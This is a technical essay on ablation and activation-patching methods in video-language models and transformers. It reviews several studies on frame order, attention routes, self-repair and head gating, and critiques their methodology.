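The simplest correction is to score every question. If the experiment needs a filter, a matched control cut on the questions that pass it shows how many answers change from a disturbance of that size alone.

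Another option is to select the questions the model answers correctly in one version and measure the effect of the cut on another version, such as one with the options reversed. In the earlier example, the model reliably answers 40 of 100 questions and guesses another 30 correctly, so 70 are selected. If reversing the options reshuffles its guesses, it gets the 40 reliable answers and about 15 of the 30 guesses right on the second version, or 55 out of 70. A cut that only reshuffles the guesses again also leaves about 55 right, so the measured effect correctly comes out at about zero.

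Kim and colleagues' analysis of failures shows recoveries that their filter excludes. Blocking attention between frames made the wrong answer less likely on some Action Antonym questions that the model had got wrong. It made the wrong answer more likely on others, perhaps because the model relied on what a still scene suggests. The loss over all the questions in the task must be smaller than 24.1 points.

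But selection probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Blocking the same attention in the second half of the network caused only tiny drops, which is weak evidence because those layers have little influence on the answer. A comparison on Video-MME, a benchmark of varied videos, is stronger evidence. Blocking attention between frames consistently lowered the answer's probability on questions about actions, but had a much smaller and more variable effect on questions about spatial perception, many of which can be answered from a single frame. If the blocking merely disturbed the model, it should have consistently lowered the probability on both kinds of question.

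### Do the two studies conflict?

Gou and colleagues tested LongVA, InternVideo2.5, LLaVA-Video and LLaVA-OneVision, each with about 7 billion parameters. Their design differs from that of Kim and colleagues in nearly every respect:

| | Kim and colleagues | Gou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Five TVBench tasks | Video-MME, MVBench, EgoSchema |
| Frames per video | 8 | 32 |
| Layers blocked | First half, or windows of 9 | All, or windows of 4 |
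| Answers counted | Only those first correct | No filter reported |
| Measure | Accuracy and the answer's relative probability | Accuracy |

The choice of layers can't explain why Gou and colleagues found the smaller effect, since their main cut removed attention between frames from every layer. The questions and how they were selected can explain most of it. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 200 of which depend on the order of events, and a model answers 60% of each kind correctly. If the cut makes 24% of the correct answers on those 200 wrong, as in Action Antonym, the model loses about 29 correct answers, or 2.9 points of overall accuracy. The drop would be smaller if the cut also turned some wrong answers right.

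Kim and colleagues saw the same weakening on LongVideoBench, where blocking attention between frames reduced the answer's probability less than it did on the short TVBench clips. They suggest that this is because long videos contain many uninformative frames and the longer questions contain more clues to the answer.

The studies' results also agree more than their conclusions suggest. Gou and colleagues found that text tokens need no access to the video beyond about 60% of the network's depth. Kim and colleagues blocked that access after layer 20 of 32, or 63%, with almost no loss in performance. In two of the three models in the first table above, blocking attention from video to question did more harm than blocking attention between frames, the same ranking that Gou and colleagues report.

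But that ranking doesn't show where the model compares frames. Blocking the text from attending to the video in every layer removes the video entirely, because the language model has no other route from the frames to the answer. Blocking attention between frames still lets the text read every frame. Blocking text-to-video attention will therefore necessarily hurt performance more on any question that requires the video, whichever tokens compare the frames.

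Gou and colleagues also used their findings to save computation. In LLaVA-Video, dropping all video tokens after layer 18 of 28 lowered accuracy on Video-MME from 62.4% to 62.0%. Also blocking attention between frames in the first eight layers lowered it to 60.0%, while accuracy on the other two benchmarks stayed within 0.3 points of the intact model. Frames could still exchange information in layers 9 to 18, so this result is compatible with the ranges Kim and colleagues identified.

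The remaining disagreement is over how the models relate frames in time. Gou and colleagues conclude that the models do this mostly through the text tokens, which retrieve the relevant information from each frame. Kim and colleagues conclude that information must first pass between the frames. Blocking attention between frames in every layer of the four models and scoring all the TVBench questions would help settle this. If the text tokens can relate the frames by themselves, accuracy on the three order tasks should stay well above 50%.

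### How the causal mask supplies the order of frames

A text token can relate two frames in time only if it can tell which came first. A language model could get this information from either the position encoding or the causal mask.

To see how a mask can carry order, take two frames, A and B. If A comes first, the model computes A's vectors without B and B's vectors with access to A. Write the results as $f(A)$ and $f(B \mid A)$. The question then reads from one of these sets:

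$$\text{A first: } \{f(A),\; f(B \mid A)\} \qquad \text{B first: } \{f(B),\; f(A \mid B)\}$$

The two sets differ even if the model has no position encoding. If attention between frames is blocked in every layer, both orders give the set $\{f(A), f(B)\}$. Because attention sums values without regard to order, only the position encoding can then carry information about which frame came first to the question tokens.

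*Causality Matters* (Shi, Long and colleagues, 2025; published by the AAAI conference in March 2026) tested the separate effects of the mask and the position numbers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and found that the model mostly follows the mask when the two disagree. The tests used TempCompass, a benchmark about actions, speed, direction and the order of events, and measured the change in the correct answer's probability in percentage points. Keeping the frames in order but reversing their position numbers lowered the probability by only 1.1 to 1.8 points. Reversing the frames but keeping each one's original position number lowered it by up to 15.5 points, with the largest drop on multiple-choice questions.

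Shi and colleagues then blocked attention in windows of five layers:

| Blocked attention | Where the effect was largest | Fall in the correct answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Between frames | Near layer 10 | 4 to 6 points |
| Video to question | Around layer 15 | Over 10 points on caption questions |
| Question to final position | Deeper layers | Over 40 points on two of four question types |
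| Video to final position | Nowhere | Close to 0 |

The stages occur in the same order as in Kim and colleagues' study. Shi and colleagues do not describe keeping only correctly answered examples, so the agreement also makes it less likely that this selection produced the pattern.

The most informative test lets the question attend to only one frame. The model merges the eight sampled frames into four. In an ordinary video, letting the question attend only to the first of these four lowered the probability by more than 8 points on multiple-choice questions, while letting it attend only to the last lowered it by less than 2. Under the causal mask, only the last frame can hold information from all the others, so this result fits the idea that evidence about order collects there.

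However, the last frame might just show the most useful content. Shi and colleagues therefore reversed the videos for yes-or-no questions where reversal makes the opposite answer true. The pattern of results also reversed. Restricting the question's attention to the frame that now came first raised the probability of the original answer, and restricting it to the frame that now came last lowered that probability the most. General damage from blocking attention would be unlikely to raise a probability, so this is good evidence that the last frame holds information about the order in which the model received the frames.

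The last frame doesn't hold all the information the model uses to answer. When Shi and colleagues let the question attend only to the last frame throughout layers 10 to 20, accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.9 points on TempCompass and by 3.2 points on NExT-QA, a set of questions about causes and the order of events.

If the models of Gou and colleagues work the same way, blocking attention between frames in every layer should leave them with only weak information about frame order. The small loss they found would then mean that their benchmarks seldom test order. But a position encoding that the intact model uses very little might still work as a backup when attention between frames is blocked. Reversing the frames with that attention blocked would test this. The test needs two runs, one in which each position number stays with its place in the sequence and one in which it moves with its frame. If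 the answers change only when the frames get new position numbers, the model is using the encoding as a backup.

### What the 2026 studies confirm and dispute

Testa and colleagues confirm that the video's information reaches the answer through the words of the prompt. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B with 16 frames per video, and chose between the two sentences by which one the model found more probable. Their text-only baseline makes it possible to calculate how much of the video's benefit each cut removes:

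| Model and question type | Text only | With video | Prompt text blocked from video | Share of the video's benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, spatial | 54% | 67% | 55% | 90% |
| Qwen, causal | 62% | 81% | 66% | 82% |
| LLaVA, spatial | 55% | 68% | 57% | 82% |
| LLaVA, causal | 66% | 81% | 68% | 84% |

The shares are approximate because the accuracies are rounded. The response could still attend to every video token, but this recovered only a small part of the benefit. Blocking only the response instead changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Within the prompt, the answer options mattered most and the instruction hardly mattered. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding about option words. It also doesn't contradict the route through the question that they found on two tasks, because the instruction here, "Choose the correct description", names no object to look for.

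Their results on temporal questions are much harder to use, because an ablation can't reveal much about how a model routes temporal information when the measure barely registers that information in the intact model. With the video, the two models scored 43% and 44%, although they reached 77% and 73% when they only had to answer "A" or "B". The scoring method seems responsible for much of this. About a third of the temporal pairs contain the word "while", and on those the models chose the true sentence only 13% and 17% of the time. They did about as badly on these pairs without the video, which suggests that they prefer certain wordings whatever the video shows. Testa and colleagues suggest that this bias and a difficulty with sequences could both explain the results.

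*CIRCUITPROBE* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ablated video tokens instead of connections. It replaced the tokens that cover an object with an average image token and asked the model about that object. In the video-trained LLaVA-NeXT, replacing an average of 354 object tokens lowered accuracy on open-ended questions from 100% to 17.3%, while replacing 900 random tokens left it at 89.3%.

The starting point of 100% comes from a filter stricter than that of Kim and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly and then got wrong when they masked the object. This almost guarantees that removing the object's tokens will lower accuracy sharply, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about video questions in general. In the image-trained LLaVA-OneVision, replacing 100, 500 or 900 random tokens lowered accuracy by 14.8, 15.1 and 14.7 points. In a 34-billion-parameter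 LLaVA-NeXT, replacing 13 tokens that had unusually large vectors lowered it by 45 points, and replacing 900 random ones lowered it by 40. A loss that doesn't grow with the number of tokens replaced probably doesn't measure missing information. It may come from borderline answers that change under any disturbance, or from a mismatch between the scored baseline and the ablated runs. In either case, the random control is a better baseline than 100%.

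Zhang and colleagues also blocked the final position from attending to different tokens, and their results seem to disagree with the other studies. In the video-trained LLaVA-NeXT, blocking the object's tokens in all layers lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points, whereas Kim and colleagues and Shi and colleagues found almost no direct route from the video to the final position. But blocking them in any single group of layers, from the earliest to the latest, already lowered accuracy by 25 to 30 points. If the route were in particular layers, the loss should peak there, so this may be the same constant loss again.

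Blocking everything except the object lowered performance by 97 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model first has to read the wider visual context. But their description of the mask, "all tokens except the object", would include the question, and a model that can't read the question will fail whatever the video shows. Repeating the test with only the non-object video tokens blocked would distinguish between the two explanations.

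Both studies find that the models are sensitive to frame order, but they interpret this differently. Reversing the video lowered accuracy on the filtered questions by 21 points in Qwen2.5-VL and by about 46 in two versions of LLaVA-OneVision, while shuffling the frames did less harm. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models accumulate evidence with a bias towards recent frames and don't represent the change itself. They also cite examples in which tokens still correspond to "sitting" after a person has begun to stand up. Shi and colleagues interpret a similar sensitivity as true inference about order. The results on reversed yes-or-no questions favour their interpretation, at least for Qwen, because there is no particular reason for a model that only weighted recent frames more heavily to reverse its pattern along with the correct answer.

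The results also differ for late layers. Zhang and colleagues amplified heads in layers 20 to 25 of Qwen2.5-VL that spread their attention over many frames, and gained 2.4 points on TempCompass. Shi and colleagues removed every video token from layers 20 to 28 of the same model, and TempCompass scores stayed within 0.2 points. Both results can be true, because strengthening an unnecessary connection can still change the model's answers. But the 2.4-point gain is the largest among 36 combinations of model, frame count and layer range, most of which changed the score by less than half a point, so it needs to be confirmed on other questions.

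### Information in stored keys and values

A language model processes the whole prompt once and stores every token's keys and values from each layer in a key-value cache. It then generates its answer one token at a time, using the cache to attend to earlier tokens. The cache saves computation, but it can make an attention knockout ineffective.

Suppose a researcher wants to remove the video and blocks attention to the video tokens only while the model writes its answer. The question tokens have already read from the video by then. For question token $j$ in layer $l$, the stored vectors are

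$$k_j^{\,l} = W_K\, x_j^{\,l-1}, \qquad v_j^{\,l} = W_V\, x_j^{\,l-1}, \qquad x_j^{\,l-1} = x_j^{\,0} + \sum_{n<l} \left(a_j^{\,n} + m_j^{\,n}\right)$$

where $a_j^n$ and $m_j^n$ are what attention and the MLP added in layer $n$ (leaving out normalisation). Every $a_j^n$ may contain something from the video. The new token never attends to a video token, but it reads $k_j^l$ and $v_j^l$.

Suppose a question token has a stored value of 5, of which 3 comes from the word itself and 2 from the video. If the researcher blocks attention to all the video tokens only after the model has processed the prompt, an answer token that gives the question token half of its attention still receives 2.5, of which 1.0 comes from the video. If the researcher applies the block while the model processes the prompt, the stored value is 3 and the answer token receives 1.5. Kaduri and colleagues used this difference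 to show that the request's tokens hold a summary of the image.

The same thing happens when a block starts partway through the network. Shi and colleagues deleted the video tokens from the cache in layers 20 to 28, but the question's keys and values in those layers still contained the visual information that the question tokens had received in layers 1 to 19. Their unchanged scores show that the transfer had finished by layer 20, but the late layers may still use visual information.

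To remove the information itself, the researcher has to discard any cache from an unablated run and process the prompt again with the mask in place. This is easy to forget when scoring several possible answers to one prompt, because reusing the cache saves a lot of time. Testa and colleagues avoided the problem by applying the mask in all layers during a single pass over the input.

Longer answers give visual information another route to the final position, through the earlier words of the answer. Kim and colleagues tracked how a model produced successive verbs when describing videos, such as "swings" and then "runs" for a baseball player. With each verb, the final position read more from the earlier words of the answer and less from the video and the question. The keys and values of those earlier words may contain visual information. Even with a fresh cache, the text "A boy swings a bat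 and" reveals much of what the video shows if the intact model generated it. Zhang and colleagues used the neutral opening "The object is", which avoids this problem.

Once every route from the video is supposedly blocked, researchers can check for any of these leaks by replacing the video with a different one of the same length and keeping the text the same. If the output probabilities change by more than rounding error, some information about the video is still getting through.

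## Which claims about routing an ablation can support

Suppose that cutting attention between neighbouring tubelets in V-JEPA 2 lowers a direction probe's score, while a matched control cut does not. The model's performance then depends on those connections, but information about direction may not travel through them. The claims below run roughly from weakest to strongest, and each needs its own evidence.

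| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The intact model's performance depends on this component | Removing it does more harm than a matched control, whatever the replacement |
| The dependence is specific to direction | The cut harms direction but spares speed, and another cut harms speed but spares direction |
| These routes suffice | The model still performs well when it keeps only these routes |
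| This route carries direction | When the researcher inserts the route's content from another clip, the decoded direction changes to that clip's direction |
| This is the algorithm | The hypothesis predicts the results of interventions that nobody used to form it |

Showing specificity requires two ablations because speed may be easier to decode than direction. If it is, mild general damage would remove direction first, and a single ablation would look specific to direction. Kadem and Zheng add that one head can serve several functions depending on context, so removing it may degrade information about several variables even if the functions are separate.

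The order is only rough. A route can carry direction without the model depending on it, because another route may carry direction too.

### Two routes to the same answer

Suppose information about direction can reach the probe by route A or route B. Each route has strength 1 when intact and 0 when cut. The probe's score is the larger of the two strengths if either route is enough, the smaller if the model needs both, and their average if their contributions add up.

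| How the routes combine | Loss from cutting A | Loss from cutting B | Loss from cutting both | Joint loss minus the sum of the single losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Both needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Contributions add up | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

If either of two attention routes is enough on its own, cutting one causes no loss in performance, even though cutting both causes the full loss. If the model needs both routes, cutting either one causes the full loss, so adding the two losses would attribute 200% of the performance to them. The loss from a single cut measures a route's share of the performance only if the routes' contributions are additive, and checking this requires cutting both at once.

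GPT-2 small, for example, has routes that replace each other. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied how the model completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. Removing the three main heads that copy the name changed the correct name's lead over the other by only 0.28 logits, out of 2.57. Removing these heads together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

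Two situations can produce the zeros in the table's first row. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) distinguishes overdetermination, where both routes act together, from preemption, where B acts only if A fails. The difference matters for a claim about routing because under preemption the intact model uses only A. Gong and colleagues tested for preemption by removing the main heads and freezing the backup heads at their outputs from the intact model. If those outputs had been enough, the name would have kept its lead. The lead fell sharply, so the backup heads must normally change their output when the main heads are missing.

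Keeping only chosen routes can show that they are enough for the model to do the task, but not that the model needs them. If routes A and B are each enough on their own, the model passes the test with either one. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) shows that the smallest set of connections that reproduces a model's behaviour includes only one branch of each either-or pair. Kim and colleagues preserved a video-language model's accuracy by keeping only the routes they had identified. This showed that those routes were enough, but other routes may have been enough too.

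To tell whether either of two routes is enough or the model needs both, a researcher can cut one route in one experiment and restore one in another. For the restoring experiment, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), the researcher starts from a run in which neither route has the right information and puts one route's information back. If either route is enough, restoring one brings back the answer, although cutting one has no effect. If the model needs both, restoring one does nothing, but cutting one destroys the answer.

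### Later layers can compensate

A second route may also appear only in response to the ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer than before. Late MLPs, which normally reduce the leading answer's logit, also reduced it less. When the ablated layer was around the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the answer's lost logit. Earlier researchers had suspected that such self-repair came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but this model had been trained without it.

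Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair after removing single heads too, using ordinary training text instead of one kind of prompt. It was partial and varied greatly from word to word, sometimes exceeding the original loss. Some of it involved no later head or MLP at all. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. If the correct word has logit $\ell$, the head contributes $D$ of it directly, and the old scaling factor is $r$ times the new one, then rescaling alone gives

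$$\Delta \ell = (r-1)\,\ell - r D$$

With $\ell = 10$, $D = 0.5$ and $r = 1.02$, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offset averages around 30% of a head's direct effect, but treat the figure as a rough indication.

Later components can respond in two ways that an ablation can't distinguish. In this table, a head contributes 1 to the answer, and the numbers for the later component are chosen to give equal losses.

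| Later component | Intact: head + later = total | Head removed: head + later = total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.3 |
| Backup | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 0.7 = 0.7 | 0.3 |

Ablating a head may cause only a small loss in performance because a later component compensates. If that component was already opposing the head in the intact model and stops once the head is removed, the small loss accurately measures the head's net contribution. If the component is a backup that takes over only after the ablation, the small loss understates how much the intact model relies on the head. Measuring the component's output before the ablation shows which case applies.

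Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair comes from counterweights. They gave four language models true and false statements to judge, and gradually changed the signal in one or two important neurons from its normal strength through zero to its reverse. The contribution of most later components changed along a nearly straight line, whereas a backup that switches on should respond little at first and then jump. Of the 81 components they tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights.

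They also found only counterweights among the seven heads that followed this pattern in GPT-2's name circuit, but Gong and colleagues describe dormant backups in the same circuit. The dispute is therefore unresolved even for one of the best-studied circuits. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they checked to rescaling. This is far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, but the two figures come from different tasks and kinds of component.

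All these experiments used language models. Self-repair remains untested on video, where it may well work differently. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other's output in five of seven language model families, even without an ablation. It also cites work on image transformers in which layers tend to reinforce each other.

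In V-JEPA 2, a researcher could look for self-repair with a linear direction probe on the final layer. Setting aside the effect of the final normalisation, they could apply the probe's weights to each head's output to get that head's contribution to the decoded direction. Comparing these contributions before and after an ablation would show which later heads had changed.

### Sorting heads by whether they help

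Removing heads in every possible combination would take far too long. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) instead train one gate per head, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output, and leave the model's own weights unchanged. They train the gates to make the correct text as probable as possible. They first use this objective alone, then continue from the resulting gates in two separate runs, one that slightly favors open gates and one that slightly favors closed ones.

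| Role of the head | Gate when pushed open | Gate when pushed closed |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating (helps the task) | Open | Open |
| Interfering (hinders it) | Closed | Closed |
| Irrelevant (does neither) | Open | Closed |

In four Llama 3 language models, about 63% of heads were irrelevant to a set of grammar tasks and 26% were facilitating. For mathematics, 39% were irrelevant and 53% were facilitating. When Nam and colleagues removed heads by label, performance fell, stayed about the same or rose, as expected for each label.

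But the labels changed between training runs. On the grammar tasks, between 68% and 73% of heads, depending on the model, were facilitating in at least one of ten runs, but no more than 1.5% were facilitating in all ten. This can happen in the two-route model, where either A or B suffices. The push towards closed gates can shut one of them at random, so A may be facilitating and B irrelevant in one run, and the reverse in another. "Irrelevant" therefore means that the model can do without the head while certain other heads remain, though the intact model may still use it.

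Nam and colleagues also trained gates to remove one ability while preserving another, which is close to the two-way test of specificity. The model had to perform word tasks, such as forming plurals, either from ten examples or from a written instruction. They trained the gates on five tasks and tested them on a sixth. When the sixth task was forming plurals, gates trained to remove learning from examples lowered accuracy from 98% to 0% with examples, but also from 98% to 21% with instructions. Gates trained to remove instruction following lowered accuracy to 0% with instructions, but only to 92% with examples. The two abilities therefore seem partly separable, although the gates removed instruction following more selectively than learning from examples.

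Causal head gating is also untested on video. Later work also studies language models. For example, *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) applies the method to their overconfident errors. For V-JEPA 2, a researcher could train gates to reduce a direction probe's performance while preserving a speed probe's, and then do the reverse. The model has 384 heads and the rolling-ball dataset has only 392 clips, so the gates could easily overfit, and the researcher would need to test them on new clips. Because a closed gate is a zero ablation, the researcher would also need to check the result with mean ablation.

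### Carrying a variable or enabling its transfer

A component can be necessary for direction without transmitting it. Suppose head C writes $d = +1$ when a ball moves right and $d = -1$ when it moves left. Head E writes a scale $s = 3$ on every clip with a moving ball, and a later MLP computes $y = s \times d$, whose sign gives the direction. For a clip in which the ball moves right:

| Intervention | Output $y$ |
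|---|---|
| None | +3 |
| Set C to zero | 0 |
| Set E to zero | 0 |
| Give C its output from a clip moving left | −3 |
| Give E its output from a clip moving left | +3 |

Zeroing either C or E destroys the direction, but only C carries it, because swapping in C's content from the other clip changes the answer to "left" and swapping in E's does not. The two-way test of specificity would miss this difference if nothing else used E's scale. In a real encoder, an enabling head might mark where the ball is so that a later head can find it, or change a vector's length enough to cross an MLP's threshold.

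Mean ablation would leave E at 3 and not change the output, so it identifies E as an enabler as long as the scale is constant. But if E outputs 1 for a faint ball and 5 for a bright one, mean ablation also changes the output, even though E still carries no information about direction. The researcher then needs to swap E's output between two clips with equally bright balls. Fixed attention kernels can't show whether E carries direction either, because they test whether a head needs to adapt its attention to the clip, not which variable it passes on.

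### Activation patching between matched clips

Activation patching makes this swap inside a real model. The researcher runs a donor clip and stores the output of the component under test, then runs a recipient clip with the stored output in place of the component's own. A probe trained on the intact model then decodes the direction. If the component carries direction, the decoded value should move towards the donor's.

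The clips should differ in direction and as little else as possible. In the rolling-ball dataset, every clip has seven partners with the same speed and start but another direction, which gives 392 × 7 = 2,744 ordered pairs. With $u(\theta) = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, the researcher can fit the decoded vector $\hat u$ over all pairs as

$$\hat u \approx c_r\, u(\theta_{\text{recipient}}) + c_d\, u(\theta_{\text{donor}})$$

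Without patching, a good probe gives $c_r \approx 1$ and $c_d \approx 0$. If patching only destroys information, $c_r$ falls and $c_d$ stays near zero. If the component carries direction, $c_d$ rises. A rise in $c_d$ is much harder to explain by distribution shift than a drop in accuracy is, because general damage is unlikely to turn the decoded direction by the right angle for each of seven donors.

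Measuring only how far the output has moved from recipient to donor would miss this distinction. If a patch erased all information about direction, the probe would predict the centre of the circle, which is equally far from both directions, so the patch would appear to have moved the output exactly halfway to the donor.

A head's output also includes what the token read from itself, so patching the whole output doesn't show that direction came from another time step. For a claim about routing, the researcher can replace only the values that cross the connections in question, $C$, and keep the recipient's attention weights:

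$$o_i' = \sum_{j \in C} \alpha_{ij}(X)\, v_j(X') + \sum_{j \notin C} \alpha_{ij}(X)\, v_j(X)$$

Here $X$ is the recipient clip and $X'$ is the donor. If the decoded direction follows the donor after patching, information about direction can pass through those connections. If it doesn't, another route may be outweighing the patched one, so the next step is to patch both routes or ablate the other one first.

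Like resample ablation, patching can combine vectors that never occur together naturally. One head's output may encode a ball moving left in the lower corner while the others encode a ball moving right in the middle. Later layers may then respond as if there were two balls or none.

A useful control is to patch from donors with the same direction as the recipient but a different speed or starting position. If these patches also lower $c_r$, the mismatch between clips causes some of the drop. Patching every token's entire residual stream at one layer would avoid mixed states, but it can't show which route carries direction, because everything after that layer would repeat the donor's run.

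### A strike and a gutter ball

Chereddy (2026), in *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose*, applied patching to ViViT, a 12-layer video transformer trained to name human actions. The study used two ten-second bowling videos, one where the ball hits the pins and one where it goes into the gutter. ViViT labels both "bowling", so Chereddy asked whether and how it represents the outcome internally. The average size of the difference between the two videos' internal vectors grew from about 75 at layer 5 to over 250 in the last layer, and Chereddy treats this difference as the signal for success or failure.

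Chereddy then patched one component at a time from the strike into the gutter video. Although the paper refers to attention heads, each patch replaced the output of a layer's whole attention block or its MLP. "Recovery" compares the resulting change in the last layer with the original difference between the videos:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\lVert \Delta_{\text{patch}} \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_{\text{orig}} \rVert} \times \operatorname{sign}(\Delta_{\text{patch}} \cdot \Delta_{\text{orig}}) \times 100\%$$

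| Layer | Recovery, attention block | Recovery, MLP |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.4% | 60.2% |
| 5 | 50.2% | 57.5% |
| 6 | 43.6% | 49.1% |
| 7 | 40.4% | 42.6% |
| 8 | 37.7% | 42.1% |
| 9 | 44.4% | 58.7% |
| 10 | 47.6% | 43.4% |

Chereddy concludes that attention gathers evidence and MLPs compose it into the concept of success. The recovery measure can't support this conclusion, because it counts the full size of the change a patch produces and uses only the sign of that change's agreement with the direction of the strike. Suppose the original difference has length 100, and a patch produces a change of length 50 with a cosine of 0.1 to that difference. Recovery is 50%, but the vector has moved only 5% of the way towards the strike. Dividing $\Delta_{\text{patch}} \cdot \Delta_{\text{orig}}$ by $\lVert \Delta_{\text{orig}} \rVert^2$ would give 5%. The fourteen recoveries also add up to 672%, so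 they aren't shares of one signal. Even with a better measure, a somewhat larger effect from MLPs wouldn't show that they compose what attention gathered.

Chereddy ablated tokens rather than attention heads, zeroing the 313 tokens (10%) that contributed most to the label "bowling". The label's logit fell by 0.34 for the strike (from 17.00 to 16.66) and by 0.02 for the gutter ball. Chereddy takes this as evidence that the model computes the outcome separately from the label. But the experiment measured only the label, so it shows only that ViViT can recognise bowling without those tokens. Testing for a separate outcome signal would also require measuring that signal after the ablation.

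With only one pair of videos, the outcome can't be separated from the other differences between them, such as the background, as Chereddy acknowledges. A linear probe distinguished the two videos perfectly from the first layer, which Chereddy rightly attributes to superficial differences. The growth of the difference in later layers isn't good evidence of an outcome signal either, because any two bowling videos might show it. Comparing two strikes would provide a baseline. A convincing test of carrying would use many strikes and gutter balls, train an outcome probe on some, and check on the others whether the decoded outcome matches the donor's.

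### Testing an algorithm

Even a clean patching result doesn't show how the model uses the information. A natural hypothesis is that V-JEPA 2 computes direction by subtracting a ball's earlier position from its later one. In paired rolling-ball clips where the balls start in the same place but roll in different directions, their positions soon differ too, so a patch that transfers position could change the decoded direction just as a patch that transfers direction would.

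Two clips with the same direction can separate these possibilities. In the recipient, the ball moves from column 4 of the grid to column 7. In the donor, it moves from column 9 to column 12. Both balls move three columns to the right. The researcher patches only what the later tokens read about the earlier time step, before any information about the earlier position has reached them by another route. If the model subtracts positions, it should now compute

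$$7 - 9 = -2$$

and the probe should decode a slower movement to the left, which occurs in neither clip. If the patched route carries a direction that the model has already computed, the probe should still decode movement to the right. Repeating this with many pairs of positions would test whether the decoded direction and speed both follow the subtraction.

Ahmad and colleagues used similar logic in their test. They fitted their straight lines to three signal strengths and predicted each component's contribution at two others, with a median error of at most 9% of the component's range. They note that another smooth curve might have predicted these contributions equally well, because the new strengths lay between the fitted ones. Their lines also describe how strongly components respond to a signal, not how the model determines whether a statement is true. The subtraction hypothesis makes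 a riskier prediction because it specifies an output that neither clip would produce by itself.
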